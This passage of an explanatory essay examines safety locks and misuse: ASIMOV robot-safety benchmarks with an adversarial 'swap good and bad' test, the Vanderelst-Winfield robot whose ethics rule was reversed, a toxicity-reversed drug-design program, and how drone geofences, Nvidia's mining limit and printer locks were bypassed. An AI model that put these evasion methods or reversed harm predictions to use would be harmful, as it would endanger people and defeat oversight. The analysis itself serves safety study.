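The program catches 95% of real weapons, but only about 1.9% of its alarms are real. Mock weapons are so much more common that the small percentage mistaken for real ones outnumbers the real weapons caught. Staff would get more than fifty false alarms for each true one, and they might well start to dismiss alarms without looking, much as the Therac-25's operators got used to pressing the key to proceed.

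Even if the program raised false alarms for only 0.1% of mock weapons and still caught 95% of real ones, about half of all alarms would be false. In practice, designers usually reduce false alarms by making the program less sensitive, so it also misses more real weapons.

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of such a program. The program in the example makes 5,000 mistakes in 100,000 inspections, an error rate of 5%. A program that never raised an alarm would miss all 100 real guns but make no other mistakes, so its error rate would be 0.1%.

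### When someone chooses the gun

The figures above assume that devices are drawn at random from a known mix. In that case, only about one in 19,000 devices that pass inspection is a real weapon. But someone who wants the robot to kill a recruit will deliberately bring a real gun, and he can choose one that the program is likely to miss.

Suppose there are twenty equally common models of real gun, and the program always recognises nineteen and always misses the other. Its average detection rate is 95%, but an attacker who learns which model it misses can use that model and evade detection every time.

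More generally, let qᵢ be the share of real guns that are of model i, and let mᵢ be the program's miss rate for that model. A test on a typical mix of guns measures the average miss rate, Σqᵢmᵢ. An attacker who is free to choose any model can pick the one with the largest mᵢ, and the average is a poor guide to how large that is.

Look-alikes raise the largest miss rate. If the camera cannot distinguish a real gun from a mock one, a program that flags the real gun 95% of the time also flags the mock one 95% of the time. A program can achieve 95% detection with 5% false alarms only if most of the real guns in its test looked different from most of the mock ones. That is least likely on a training ground, because realistic mock guns make for better practice.

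The misses might instead be random, so that any real gun has a 5% chance of passing on each attempt. An attacker who could keep trying would then have about a 51% chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts (1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.51). Guards could prevent this by investigating the attacker's first alarm, but they would have to take it seriously after dozens of false ones.

### Testing a robot's judgement of danger

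A good guard would judge a gun by its context as well as its appearance, noticing if a stranger had brought it or if there was live ammunition on the table. Robot developers now use large models that interpret images and text, and these can take such context into account. Researchers at Google DeepMind have built the ASIMOV series of benchmarks to measure how well the models do this.

Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) introduced the first version in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*. They took ordinary photographs of homes and offices, had one model propose a dangerous change, such as adding a small child or a chainsaw, and had another model edit the picture. They then generated instructions for a robot in that scene and asked whether each was undesirable. They drew other questions from hospital injury reports, ethical dilemmas and science fiction. The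 evaluation set has 2,273 instructions, 1,140 of them with human labels, and the score is how often answers agree with people's.

The researchers also tested "constitutions", lists of plain-language rules that the model receives with each question. In an adversarial version, they told the model to swap its ideas of good and bad but still follow any constitution. The scores below are for Gemini 1.5 Pro, except those for random answers.

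| Rules given to the model | Normal | Adversarial | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 53.0% | 51.2% | 52.1% |
| No constitution | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Best generated constitution | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

In normal use, the best constitution improved the score by only about four percentage points, and part of that gain may come from the wording of the question. When the model had no constitution, the researchers asked it whether an instruction was undesirable, which is vaguer than asking whether the instruction broke a rule. The constitution made a much larger difference in the adversarial test. But it was about 300,000 characters long, which makes it slow for a robot to use and hard for a person to check.

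The right answer in these tests often depends on context. Cutting through a table leg with a chainsaw is fine for a demolition robot but wrong for a robot butler clearing the table. Similarly, firing at a recruit is fine in an exercise with a mock gun. A model that handles context well will therefore permit the shot if someone gets it to classify a real gun as a mock one.

Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They tested whether a second model could catch harmful commands from a model that an attacker had compromised. The second model compared commands with camera images in seven driving situations, such as running a stop sign, and with some of the constitutions it caught all seven. They left out robots that received only text. An attacker could tell such a robot to deliver a cake that was really a bomb. They write that no constitution can catch this without a trustworthy signal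 from the world. Even a trustworthy camera would miss a bomb hidden in a cake box.

In a December 2025 video, a chatbot-driven humanoid robot shot the presenter with a BB gun. According to PC Gamer's *YouTube channel discovers a good use case for AI-powered robots*, the video was a stunt and a person helped send the commands, so it was not a controlled test.

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) presents ASIMOV-2.0, a second version of the benchmark, with 319 written scenarios, 287 short generated videos and 164 images with a stated limit on the robot's body. On the written scenarios, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the likely type of injury 92.3% of the time on average. They were less accurate on video, by 27% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% for GPT-5. Smaller, faster models that a robot could run on board generally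 scored lower.

The third part of the benchmark is the closest to the problem of a swapped payload. The model reads a description of the robot's hardware, such as the most that each arm can lift, and points to the objects in a picture that the robot can safely handle. Even though the description was correct, the models broke the stated limit in between 38.6% and 75% of cases, and the leading ones made the most errors over the shape and type of the gripper. Training can reduce these errors. After training on only 200 examples, one of Google's robotics models broke the limits less often than any of the major models.

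Those scores are for models from September 2025, and developers have since released newer ones. In July 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) announced ASIMOV-Agentic, a benchmark that tests whether a model refuses unsafe actions, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a person for help when uncertain. Google also says its new reasoning model for robots is its safest so far at following safety constraints and detecting people nearby. However, according to *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing autonomous robots, such a benchmark checks a model under test conditions and does not establish what a particular robot may do at a particular site.

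It is sensible to design a model to request help when its uncertainty is high, but a real gun that looks exactly like the usual mock one may not raise that uncertainty. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares the company's safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that the other slices should cover. Safeguards that all rely on the same camera image share a hole, because none of them can distinguish two guns that look identical in that image. A person can get the missing information by taking the gun out of the mount and checking whether it can fire.

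## Turning a protective system to harmful use

A robot that protects people has to predict what would hurt them. In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), the roboticist Alan Winfield gives an example of an ethical act in which a passer-by stops a child who is looking at her phone and walking towards a large hole in the pavement. The passer-by has to predict where she is heading and what will happen when she gets there. Someone who wanted her to fall would make the same predictions but not warn her.

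Suppose a program predicts the harm h(a) that would follow from each action a open to a robot. A protective robot takes the action with the smallest h(a), while a malicious one uses the same predictions to take the action with the largest. Protective knowledge is in this sense dual use. Anyone who takes over a protective robot gets a working predictor of harm, which may be the hardest part to build.

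### The guessing game

In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2018) tested this idea with a version of the shell game, in which a swindler hides a ball under a cup. They imagined an assistant robot with X-ray vision that points its owner to the right cup.

In the laboratory, two Nao robots, humanoids 60 cm tall, played the game in a 3 by 2.5 metre arena. Two positions on the floor served as buttons, and a robot pressed one by walking onto it. The correct button counted as a reward and the wrong one as a penalty. The red robot stood in for the human player and had no information about which button was correct. The blue robot, the assistant, received the answer at the start of each trial.

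The player set off towards one of the buttons. The Ethical Layer, a part of the assistant's program, ran three modules about once a second.

1. The generation module listed five actions: do nothing, walk to the left button, walk to the right button, point to the left button, or point to the right button.
2. The prediction module estimated where both robots would end up after each action. It worked out the player's goal from its direction of travel and extended both robots' paths. If the paths came within half a metre of each other, it predicted that the robots would stop there, because both had programs for avoiding obstacles. If the assistant pointed at a button, it predicted that the player would go to that button.
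3. The evaluation module scored the five outcomes. If the highest and lowest scores differed by more than 0.2, it made the assistant carry out the action with the highest score.

The score for each robot depends on d, the distance in metres between its final position and the wrong button:

q = 1/(1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25))).

A robot standing on the wrong button scores about 0.08. The score rises to 0.5 at 25 cm away, 0.92 at half a metre, and almost exactly 1 beyond a metre. One line of code then combines the player's score, q_human, and the assistant's score, q_robot, into the total that the evaluation module compares. Vanderelst and Winfield wrote three versions of that line and left the rest of the program unchanged.

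- Ethical: q = q_human
- Competitive: q = q_robot
- Aggressive: q = −q_human

### One trial in numbers

Suppose the left button is correct and the player heads for the right one. The paper does not give the distances, so this example assumes the buttons are 2 metres apart, and the assistant starts halfway between them and can reach either one before the player does.

| Assistant's action | Predicted result | Ethical score | Competitive score | Aggressive score |
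|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Player presses the wrong button | 0.076 | 0.999 | −0.076 |
| Walk left | Assistant presses the correct button, player the wrong one | 0.076 | 1.000 | −0.076 |
| Walk right | Assistant presses the wrong button, player stops half a metre short | 0.924 | 0.076 | −0.924 |
| Point left | Player presses the correct button | 1.000 | 0.999 | −1.000 |
| Point right | Player presses the wrong button | 0.076 | 0.999 | −0.076 |

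The ethical assistant points left, and the player changes course. The competitive assistant ignores the player and walks to the left button. This action outscores the next best by less than a thousandth, because the formula gives higher scores for being farther from the wrong button and the assistant is already a metre away from it. For the aggressive assistant, three actions tie for the highest score, and in the experiment it did nothing and let the player lose.

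When the player headed for the correct button, the ethical assistant did nothing. The competitive one walked to the same button and blocked the player's path. The aggressive one pointed to the wrong button, and the player turned and went there. By the numbers above, pointing to the wrong button would score −0.076 in this case, and every other action about −1.

Vanderelst and Winfield plotted only three runs of each of these six situations, but more runs would not have added much, because the behaviour follows from the formula. They call the result "hardly surprising" themselves. The narrow task is a more serious limit. The player was programmed to obey whenever the assistant pointed, so the prediction module's assumption about the player was bound to be right. A person who had lost several games on the assistant's advice would probably stop taking it. The experiment also used overhead cameras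 to track both robots' positions, which a robot in someone's home could not rely on.

The experiment shows how little of the program someone has to change. Because the researchers made the change in their own code, it doesn't show how hard it would be for an outsider to get access.

The aggressive assistant also did nothing worse than mislead the player, because its five actions did not include shoving. A system with a reversed score can only select the most harmful action that its generation module offers.

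### A drug-design program with its penalty reversed

Researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals made a similar change to a program the company uses to design medicines. The program normally penalises molecules it predicts to be toxic. After an arms control conference invited the company to speak about possible misuse of such programs, the researchers reversed the penalty so that the program rewarded toxicity. It generated 40,000 molecules that it rated as highly toxic, according to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022). Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reports that this took less than six hours of computing time.

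Nobody made any of the molecules. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of cancer drug design, points out that the study showed how easily someone can redirect such a program, but not how toxic the particular molecules it designed would be. The robots did carry out their harmful choices, but only in a guessing game with nothing at stake.

A reversed robot can mislead only the people it meets, and its owner can switch it off. The drug program produces a list that people can copy and keep even after someone corrects the program, so it is more important to control who can run it.

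The researchers recommended offering such models through a public-facing interface and releasing the code and data only on request. They also wanted a hotline for reporting misuse to the authorities, better ethical training for students, discussion at major scientific conferences, efforts to raise awareness of dual use, and statements of wider impact in funding applications. The interface would limit who could reverse a model, but none of these measures would make the model harder to reverse. Removing toxicity data from its training would make it harder to reverse, but the model could then no longer steer its designs away from toxic molecules.

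### Reversing a goal and deleting a rule

The guessing game also shows the effect of deleting the protective rule instead of reversing it. Suppose the evaluation module gives every action a score of zero. The highest and lowest scores are then equal, so the module never intervenes and the assistant stands still. A player who chooses at random then reaches the correct button half the time. If the assistants behave as they did in the plotted runs, the player's success rate with the ethical assistant is 100%. Deleting the rule would cut that rate to 50%, and reversing it, as in the aggressive assistant, would cut it to zero.

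The player never reaches the correct button with the competitive assistant either, although that assistant's score ignores the player. The assistant blocks the player in half the games and lets the player walk to the wrong button in the rest. An assistant whose goal ignores people can therefore leave them with as few wins as one whose goal is to work against them.

Deleting a protective rule makes the robot about as dangerous as one that never had the rule. Reversing the rule can make it more dangerous than that, because the robot then uses its predictions to find harmful actions. For example, the training robot has a rule against aiming at medics. If someone deletes that rule, the robot treats medics like everybody else on the field, whereas reversing it makes the robot target them specifically.

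But deletion can be just as deadly as reversal when the harm takes no special knowledge. If the robot is already aiming a real gun at a recruit, removing the rule that blocks the shot is enough to kill him. Reversal adds the most danger when the harm is hard to cause without good predictions, as when someone wants to mislead a person or search a vast number of molecules for poisons.

### Is the ethical rule to blame?

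Vanderelst and Winfield seriously doubt whether safety-critical robots, such as driverless cars, should make ethical decisions at all. They accept that hackers can attack any robot, but argue that an ordinary robot is much harder to turn into a weapon than an "explicitly ethical" one, whose behaviour depends on a few rules that an attacker can change.

The philosopher James Moor distinguishes explicitly ethical machines, which represent ethical principles and use them to choose what to do, from implicitly ethical machines, which merely have acceptable behaviour built in. Formosa and Ryan's *Making Moral Machines* gives the example of a cash machine that pays out the right amount without any representation of honesty.

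The experiment did not include an ordinary robot, so it did not test the claim that ordinary robots are harder to turn into weapons. That claim is doubtful for driverless cars. Formosa and Ryan describe a simple ethical car that, when it cannot avoid a crash, counts the pedestrians in each lane and swerves into the lane with fewer. Reversing this rule would make the car swerve into the lane with more. But a car without the rule still has to detect pedestrians to avoid them. An attacker who could edit its program could probably add the comparison, so having the ethical rule already in the car would save the attacker very little work.

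The knowledge that makes a protective system useful for harm is often factual. In *Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics*, Cave, Nyrup and colleagues (2018) imagine a machine that infers patients' blood sugar from camera footage and offers them insulin when the level reaches a set threshold. They consider its ethical reasoning trivial, since it only applies a fixed rule, while the factual inference is difficult. Someone who reversed the rule could use the same inference to withhold insulin from exactly the patients who need it.

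Vanderelst and Winfield's argument is more convincing for robots that model what people want and whom they trust than for robots that only avoid collisions, which would not need such models. The aggressive assistant could mislead the player because its program represented which outcome was good for the player and how the player would respond to advice.

The single line of code is a separate weakness. Winfield calls the few lines that hold a robot's ethical rules a "single point of vulnerability" in his contribution to Poulsen and colleagues. However, a one-line rule is easy to test completely, as Anderson required of a reference monitor. The assistant's rule lacked protection against tampering. Spreading the rule through thousands of lines would make it harder to reverse, but also much harder to verify. It makes more sense to keep the rule small and protect it. Even then, an attacker who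 replaces the whole evaluation module can still use the predictions.

### Checking the rules with a server

In 2016, Winfield thought that the benefits of ethical robots far outweighed the risks, as long as nobody could hack their ethics. In Robohub's *The dark side of ethical robots* (2016), he proposed that the robot contact a secure server, which would send back a cryptographic "ticket" to switch on the robot's ethical functions.

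Designers also have to decide what happens when the check fails. In Vanderelst and Winfield's 2016 preprint of *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, a failure disables the whole robot. In the 2018 paper, it disables only the ethical rules, and the robot carries on without them. Under the first design, anyone who can block the robot's connection can stop it, which could be dangerous for a car in traffic. Under the second, the same person can remove the ethical rules without touching the robot's program, though that may still be better than letting them reverse the rules.

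Vanderelst and Winfield predicted in their preprint that their own proposal would not deter determined hackers or unethical designers, and added in the 2018 paper that hackers might steal the keys. They also saw no technical defence against a dishonest manufacturer, and cited Volkswagen's cheating on diesel emissions as an example. They concluded that engineering could not guarantee security and that governments would have to regulate and legislate.

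The server would not have saved the recruit from the swapped gun either, because it checks the robot's rules, not the device in the mount. Attestation, a device's signed statement of its hardware and software, could also cover approved parts.

By February 2018, Winfield was "not so sure" about his earlier view of the balance of benefits and risks (*Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all*, Winfield, 2018). He explained in a footnote that his doubts concerned explicitly ethical robots, and that designers should still make every robot implicitly ethical. A year later, he remained sceptical about using explicitly ethical machines in the real world, but he valued research on them as a way to study moral behaviour. He wrote that only a handful of laboratory prototypes existed and that none was in practical use.

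### Replies from defenders of machine ethics

Other contributors to Poulsen and colleagues were less worried about misuse. Erica Neely argues that people can misuse almost any object. Someone could drop a heavy object from a window onto a person's head, but nobody tries to make all objects light. This is a good reply to the demand that robots be impossible to misuse, but it does not address Vanderelst and Winfield's claim that a particular safeguard makes misuse easier.

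Leaving ethics out also has a drawback. Fabio Fossa imagines a patient of sound judgement who has decided to stop eating. A care robot may keep feeding her without injuring her, but many people would think it was wronging her. A rule against physical injury would not stop the robot, because the rule doesn't cover her wishes. To respect her decision, the robot would need some of the information about her wishes that an attacker could use to manipulate her.

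Formosa and Ryan favour continuing to develop ethical machines responsibly, and they want debate about which machines suit which settings rather than acceptance or rejection of them all. Cave and colleagues also see good initial reasons for the research, as well as risks that need managing. The guessing game supports this case-by-case approach more than it supports a general ban, because its lesson depends on what a robot has to predict and what it can do.

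Adam Poulsen's reply is the most useful to a designer. He argues that the possibility of misuse is no reason to stop research, and that safe design should always take priority over a machine's ethical decisions. His example is an autonomous wheelchair that lets an impatient user take the controls. If the chair is about to hit something, it locks the user out and returns to automatic control, regardless of its ethical program's output.

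With this arrangement, reversing the ethical program would not by itself make the chair run into anyone. But the protection depends on keeping the safety stop separate from the ethical program. If the same computer runs both, someone who breaks into it might change both.

### Safeguards that are little use to an attacker

Some safeguards need no predictions about people. The table compares several examples by the information they use and what someone would gain from reversing them.

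| Safeguard | Information it uses | Result of reversing it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed force limit on a robot arm | The force of the arm | The arm pushes harder, but not at anyone in particular |
| Circuit-breaker in a kettle | The electric current | The kettle switches off in normal use |
| Proximity stop on a wheelchair | Whether something is close | The chair moves only when something is near it |
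| Recognition of medics | Who is a medic and where they are | The robot can single out medics |
| Ethical Layer in the guessing game | The player's goal and response to advice | The assistant misleads the player |
| Toxicity penalty in drug design | Which molecules are likely to be toxic | The program searches for poisons |

The kettle is Formosa and Ryan's example of a machine that is safe by design and has no representation of ethics. Its circuit-breaker responds only to the current, so an attacker learns nothing from it about the people in the kitchen.

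A fixed force limit is similar. An attacker can learn from the chest limit roughly when a push begins to hurt, but he could read that in a published standard, and the limit doesn't help the arm find a chest. Someone can still delete the limit and let the arm push at full strength, so it needs protection against tampering.

If a sensor could reliably identify which part of a worker's body was at risk, a robot arm would not always have to move slowly enough to be safe for the most delicate part. It could move faster near sturdy parts and slow down near delicate ones, which would make it more productive while protecting workers equally well. But its program would then have to keep estimating where each person nearby is easiest to hurt, which a fixed speed limit doesn't require.

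## How software locks on drones, graphics cards and 3D printers have fared

An attacker gains little by reversing a fixed limit, but he can still delete it. The owner is often best placed to do that, since he can work on the machine at home for as long as he likes. Manufacturers have put software locks into such machines for decades. The locks on drones, graphics cards and colour copiers have been in use long enough to judge. The lock on 3D printers exists only in legislation so far, and its supporters and critics both base their arguments on what happened to locks on other machines.

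### DJI's no-fly zones

DJI, a Chinese company and the world's largest drone maker, introduced geofencing in 2013. A geofence is a boundary on a digital map that a machine should not cross. The drone finds its position by GPS and compares it with a map of restricted zones. It warns the pilot through the app when it is in or near a zone, and it will not fly into one (Fortune, 2015). The lock checks only the drone's position and cannot detect what it carries.

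In January 2015, a US government employee crashed a small drone, believed to be a DJI Phantom, beside the White House. DJI brought forward an update that blocked flights over Washington and around more than 10,000 airports. Most owners could decline the update and miss only later features, according to Fortune (2015). DJI described its next big update, that December, as mandatory.

In October 2016, the Islamic State killed two Kurdish soldiers with a bomb hidden in a drone they were examining. Three months later it released a video of modified quadcopters dropping munitions in nearly a dozen attacks, according to the Combating Terrorism Center's *Islamic State and Drones* (2018). DJI then quietly added no-fly zones over large parts of Iraq and Syria to stop extremists from using its drones, according to Engadget's *DJI grounded its drones in Iraq and Syria to lock out extremists* (2017).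 DroneLife (2017) wrote that pilots would be able to get around the zones without much difficulty.

### Modified drones in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has produced many more modified drones. In the summer of 2023, a Russian volunteer group released modified firmware for the DJI Mavic 3, a quadcopter that both armies use widely. According to Shakirov's *Hackers Disrupt Russia's Drone Weaponization Network*, the firmware removed the no-fly zones and the limits on height and distance, and stopped the drone from broadcasting its identity. The group claimed 100,000 modified drones by mid-August 2024, 200,000 by early March 2025 and 250,000 by the end of May.

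Nobody has verified these figures. Sam Bendett, who studies the Russian military, questioned an earlier claim of 90,000 and argued that outsiders could not check it. Shakirov finds the numbers plausible. The reported total rose from 100,000 to 200,000 in about 200 days, or roughly 500 drones a day. The group had more than 400 service centres, so each would have needed to modify only one or two drones a day.

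DJI opposes military use of its drones and has stopped selling them to Russia and Ukraine, but both countries still obtain them through third parties, according to The Record's *Cyberattack deals blow to Russian firmware used to repurpose civilian drones*. The volunteers had to defeat the lock only once for each model. After that, each additional drone of that model needed only a visit to a service centre.

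The group then locked down its own firmware, supplying it only through laptops that connected to its server, apparently to keep it from civilians and the Ukrainians. In 2025, unidentified attackers got into the server and shut it down, and the group told its centres to disconnect their laptops. Shakirov also mentions occasional reports that a version had leaked. Like DJI, the group therefore had trouble controlling software that had to reach hundreds of places.

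### Why DJI gave up the hard block

DJI (2025) announced that from 13 January its no-fly zones in the United States would become "enhanced warning zones". The app now alerts pilots and lets them decide whether to fly there. DJI had made the same change in the UK and several EU countries a year before.

Most of the reasons that DJI gave in a follow-up post concern lawful pilots whom the lock had stopped by mistake or delayed, and none concerns modified firmware. A pilot could get instant approval from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, and still have to apply to DJI and wait for its staff to review the request by hand. This was worst for emergency services. DJI's airport zones also followed an international template that did not always match the FAA's map. In Europe too, according to benchmark.pl's *Drony DJI z nową funkcją w Europie. Współpraca z EASA*, drones sometimes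 would not take off where the official maps showed no restriction.

DJI also pointed out that regulators hold the operator responsible for a flight and had not made geofencing compulsory in over a decade. They chose Remote ID instead, which requires a drone to broadcast identifying information. DJI added that geofencing had always been a tool for education, not enforcement. The lock did enforce restrictions, since it could stop a drone from taking off, but the operators it worked on were those who only needed to be told about the restrictions.

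The change had critics. Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* reports that DJI's former policy head thought geofencing had improved safety. Hunterbrook's *China's DJI, World's Largest Drone Manufacturer, No Longer Blocks Flights Over Airports* notes that a DJI drone had hit a firefighting aircraft over California only days earlier. Hunterbrook has ties to an investment fund, so it may have a stake in how investors see such stories. DJI replied that there was "no evidence of increased risk" after the European change, but gave no figures. Commercial UAV News disputed DJI's separate claim that Remote ID makes enforcement much easier.

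Remote ID is also software on a device the owner controls. In October 2026, DJI warned of a pirated copy of its flight app that lets drones take off in blocked zones and switches off the identification signal (Seyfferth, 2026, *DJI warnt vor einer Raubkopie seiner Drohnen-App, die Flugverbote aushebelt*). A pilot who uses it avoids both the remaining blocks and the tracing that was supposed to replace the blocks already removed.

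Beijing no longer relies on the manufacturer's lock. Since 1 May 2026, nobody may buy, rent or fly a drone there without approval, and the rules also forbid hacking drone systems (Symons, He and Zhou, 2026, *China was the birthplace of recreational drones*).

### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

Nvidia's lock protected the supply of graphics cards rather than anyone's safety, but it is a good test of the technology because one company controlled every part of it. In early 2021, miners of the cryptocurrency Ethereum were buying up graphics cards, which do the necessary calculations quickly. Nvidia designed its new GeForce RTX 3060 to detect Ethereum mining and halve the mining speed, so that miners would have less reason to buy the card and gamers would be unaffected.

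The driver, the program through which a computer operates the card, throttled mining. The card checked the driver's digital signature, a code that only Nvidia could produce, to stop miners from replacing the driver. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Confirms GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining Limiter Was Accidentally Deactivated* quotes an Nvidia spokesman describing "a secure handshake between the driver, the RTX 3060 silicon, and the BIOS (firmware)".

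The card went on sale on 25 February. By mid-March, two German technology sites had found that a new driver, which Nvidia had released to developers and testers, let the card mine at full speed in some configurations. Nvidia admitted that the driver included code for internal use that removed the limit.

Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*, explains why Nvidia could not undo this release. The cards accepted the driver because it carried a genuine signature. It had no expiry date, and people had copied it to other sites before Nvidia withdrew it. Miners had been waiting for a single driver without the mining limit, since every earlier one for the card had included it.

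The handshake had worked correctly throughout. The signature identified Nvidia as the software's issuer, but a signature does not establish that the software still contains the rule. Nvidia's own driver team was therefore among those who could alter the lock, and it had done so by accident.

The lapse was only partial because the driver was for Windows, whereas large mining operations mostly used Linux, and some of its other checks for mining still worked. Nvidia released revised cards with a new version of the limit that spring. That version lasted about a year, until NiceHash, a company that runs a marketplace for mining power, announced in May 2022 that its software could restore full speed on nearly all the limited cards. Four months later, Ethereum changed its design and stopped using mining, so the limit had very little mining left to prevent.

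### The printer laws in New York and California

A 3D printer builds an object layer by layer from a digital design, usually in plastic. Some designs are for guns or parts that make a gun fire automatically. A "ghost gun" is a privately made gun with no serial number, which makes it hard for police to trace. Police recovered about 1,600 privately made guns in crimes in 2017 and nearly 27,500 in 2023, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In California and New York, a push to take aim at guns* (2026). The federal report behind those figures did not include the number made with 3D printers.

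On 27 May 2026, New York's governor signed the first law to require a lock on 3D printers. *As California Debates AB 2047, New York's Law Targeting 3D Printed Guns* (2026) explains that a state task force will recommend standards for technology that stops a printer from making illegal guns and parts. The requirement will start in 2029 at the earliest, and the state can postpone it if experts find that the technology isn't ready. Police must also report the printed guns they recover, which should make it easier to judge later whether the lock helped.

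California's governor signed a similar bill, AB 2047, on 26 September 2026. It depends on ASTM International, a private body that writes voluntary technical standards.

1. By July 2027, the state's Department of Justice must start checking every three months whether ASTM has published a standard for gun-blocking technology.
2. If it has, the department decides whether the standard shows that the technology is feasible.
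3. If it does, the department has 24 months to publish guidance or regulations.
4. A year after that, companies may no longer sell printers in California without the technology.

The sales rule would begin in about July 2030 if ASTM published a standard in time for a check in July 2027, the department approved it at once, and the guidance took the full 24 months. If no standard exists by July 2029, the department may stop looking, and the rule may never take effect. ASTM had not published a standard when the governor signed the bill. The law covers only new sales (Tom's Hardware, *California bill requiring 3D printers to block firearm printing becomes law*, 2026), so it does not apply to printers people already own.

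### Where a printer would check the design

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2047* (2026), which analyzes an earlier draft of the bill, describes how a design reaches the printer. A program called a slicer divides the model into horizontal layers and turns them into code for the printer's movements. The printer's firmware then carries out the code. The draft would have allowed a check at either stage.

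A check in the firmware covers every job, whichever program prepared it. But the firmware receives only a long list of movements, so it would have to reconstruct the shape from them, which may strain the processor in a cheap home printer. A check in the slicer can examine the complete model, but it is effective only if the printer refuses code from every other slicer.

### Why file matching and shape classification both err

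File matching compares a submitted design with a library of known gun designs. An exact match is almost never wrong, but designs missing from the library pass, and so do altered copies. Accepting approximate matches catches more altered copies but also blocks more harmless parts.

Shape classification uses a trained model to estimate whether a part could belong to a gun, so it can catch designs that nobody has listed. Its weakness is that many gun parts are plain tubes, levers and brackets. Rory Mir of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, told the Los Angeles Times that a harmless pipe or a wall hanger could resemble a gun part.

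This problem is worse when the targets are rare, as they were for the weapon-recognition program. Suppose a state has 100,000 printers with the lock and each runs two jobs a week, for a total of 10.4 million jobs a year. If 1,000 of those jobs are for gun parts, and the check catches 90% of them and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the rest, it blocks 900 gun-part jobs and about 10,400 legitimate ones, so only about one in thirteen blocked jobs is for a gun part.

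The California draft treated errors as inevitable. It called for limits on both missed gun files and false alarms, but barred the state from requiring the check to catch every gun file. Physna, a company that develops such software, says geometric search is mature enough to do the checking. It may be mature enough to find similar shapes, which engineers already use it for, but a film prop can have the same shape as a working part. The final law addresses this by exempting printers used only to make props for the entertainment industry.

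### Banknotes

People who favour gun-blocking often point out that colour copiers already block the copying of money. Many banknotes carry a pattern of five small rings, which Markus Kuhn, a computer scientist at Cambridge, identified in 2002 after a copier would not copy a euro note. He named it the EURion constellation. Copiers that detect the pattern cancel the job or spoil the copy. The check runs in the copier's firmware, and the central banks have never published a full description of it.

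Image-editing software uses a separate system that a group of central banks developed. Adobe confirmed in 2004 that it had added the system to Photoshop. The banks supplied it as finished code and did not reveal how it worked, even to Adobe.

The copier lock has lasted since the 1990s, far longer than the others, but it is unclear how much forgery it has prevented. According to the US Secret Service, inkjet and laser printers produced nearly 60% of the counterfeit money recovered in the United States in 2013, compared with less than 1% in 1995. These figures don't show that the lock failed, because printers became much better and cheaper over those years and many of the notes in circulation predated the pattern the lock detects. There might have been even more forgery without it.

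Software that detects banknotes still has a great advantage over software that detects gun parts. A central bank designs the note, so it can print on it a mark that machines recognise easily. A forger wants his copy to look like the original, so he has to reproduce the mark. Gun designs carry no such mark, and a designer can change how a part looks as long as it still works.

### The case for friction

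Supporters of these locks argue that a small obstacle stops many people who are acting on impulse or by mistake, though few think it will stop a determined expert. Barros Farrar (2026) observes in *"Blueprint Blocking" is New York's New Battleground Against Ghost Guns* that laws have changed behaviour before by removing the easiest option. Supporters of the printer laws hope for the same effect. Everytown for Gun Safety, which sponsored AB 2047, emphasises teenagers. Its examples include a youth in San Jose whom police found with two printers and 27 finished or nearly finished guns.

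The drone example gives this some support. DJI's geofence could have stopped a careless pilot beside the White House, even though it did not stop armies. But nobody seems to have measured how many flights it prevented, and the former DJI executive who defends it helped run the policy.

How much friction reduces harm depends on who causes it. In an invented example, 90 people in a state would each print one gun on a whim, and ten dealers would each print 50. A lock that deters all 90 but none of the dealers would cut the number of people making guns by 90%, but the number of guns by only about 15%, from 590 to 500. Large workshops do exist. The California Senate Judiciary Committee cites a case in Santa Rosa in which police seized three printers and 167 firearms. Even the smaller reduction could be worth having if the lock were cheap, because keeping a gun from an impulsive teenager might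 save a life.

A second reason to have a weak lock is that it can help with tracing. Someone who deliberately removes the lock has a harder time claiming an accident, and the missing identification signal may attract attention. Many colour laser printers have a related feature that adds tiny yellow dots to each page. In 2005 the EFF showed that the dots from one Xerox model recorded the printer's serial number and the time of printing. The dots may help the police trace a forged note to the printer, though they do not prevent anyone from printing one.

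### The objections

The EFF published that discovery as a warning about privacy, and it has similar worries about 3D printers. If a printer sends each design to an online service for checking, strangers may see unpublished art and trade secrets. In June 2026 the EFF also wrote that "there is no world where the mandated technology actually works as intended," according to Tom's Hardware. That claim goes too far if the state only intends to discourage casual users, but it's reasonable if the state expects to prevent printed guns.

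Barros Farrar reports a fear that the list of forbidden objects will grow. Once every 3D printer checks every design, a government could add protest whistles to the list, and companies could press it to add spare parts that they would rather sell themselves. No state has such plans, but adding an item would cost little because the main expense is building the system.

Much of the 3D printing hobby grew up around open hardware, whose makers publish their designs and let owners change the firmware. Locks pose a more basic problem for these makers, because an owner who can install any firmware can remove the lock, and a printer that prevents this is no longer open. The California draft invited solutions suited to open-source printers, provided that they were as hard to defeat as those on closed printers, which is difficult to achieve with an open design.

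The Association of 3D Printing backs both states' measures, but its chairman, Bill Decker, told the Los Angeles Times that "it's not going to work" and called the effort mostly a political statement. He expects criminals to alter their designs or print them elsewhere.

### Why the banknote lock lasted

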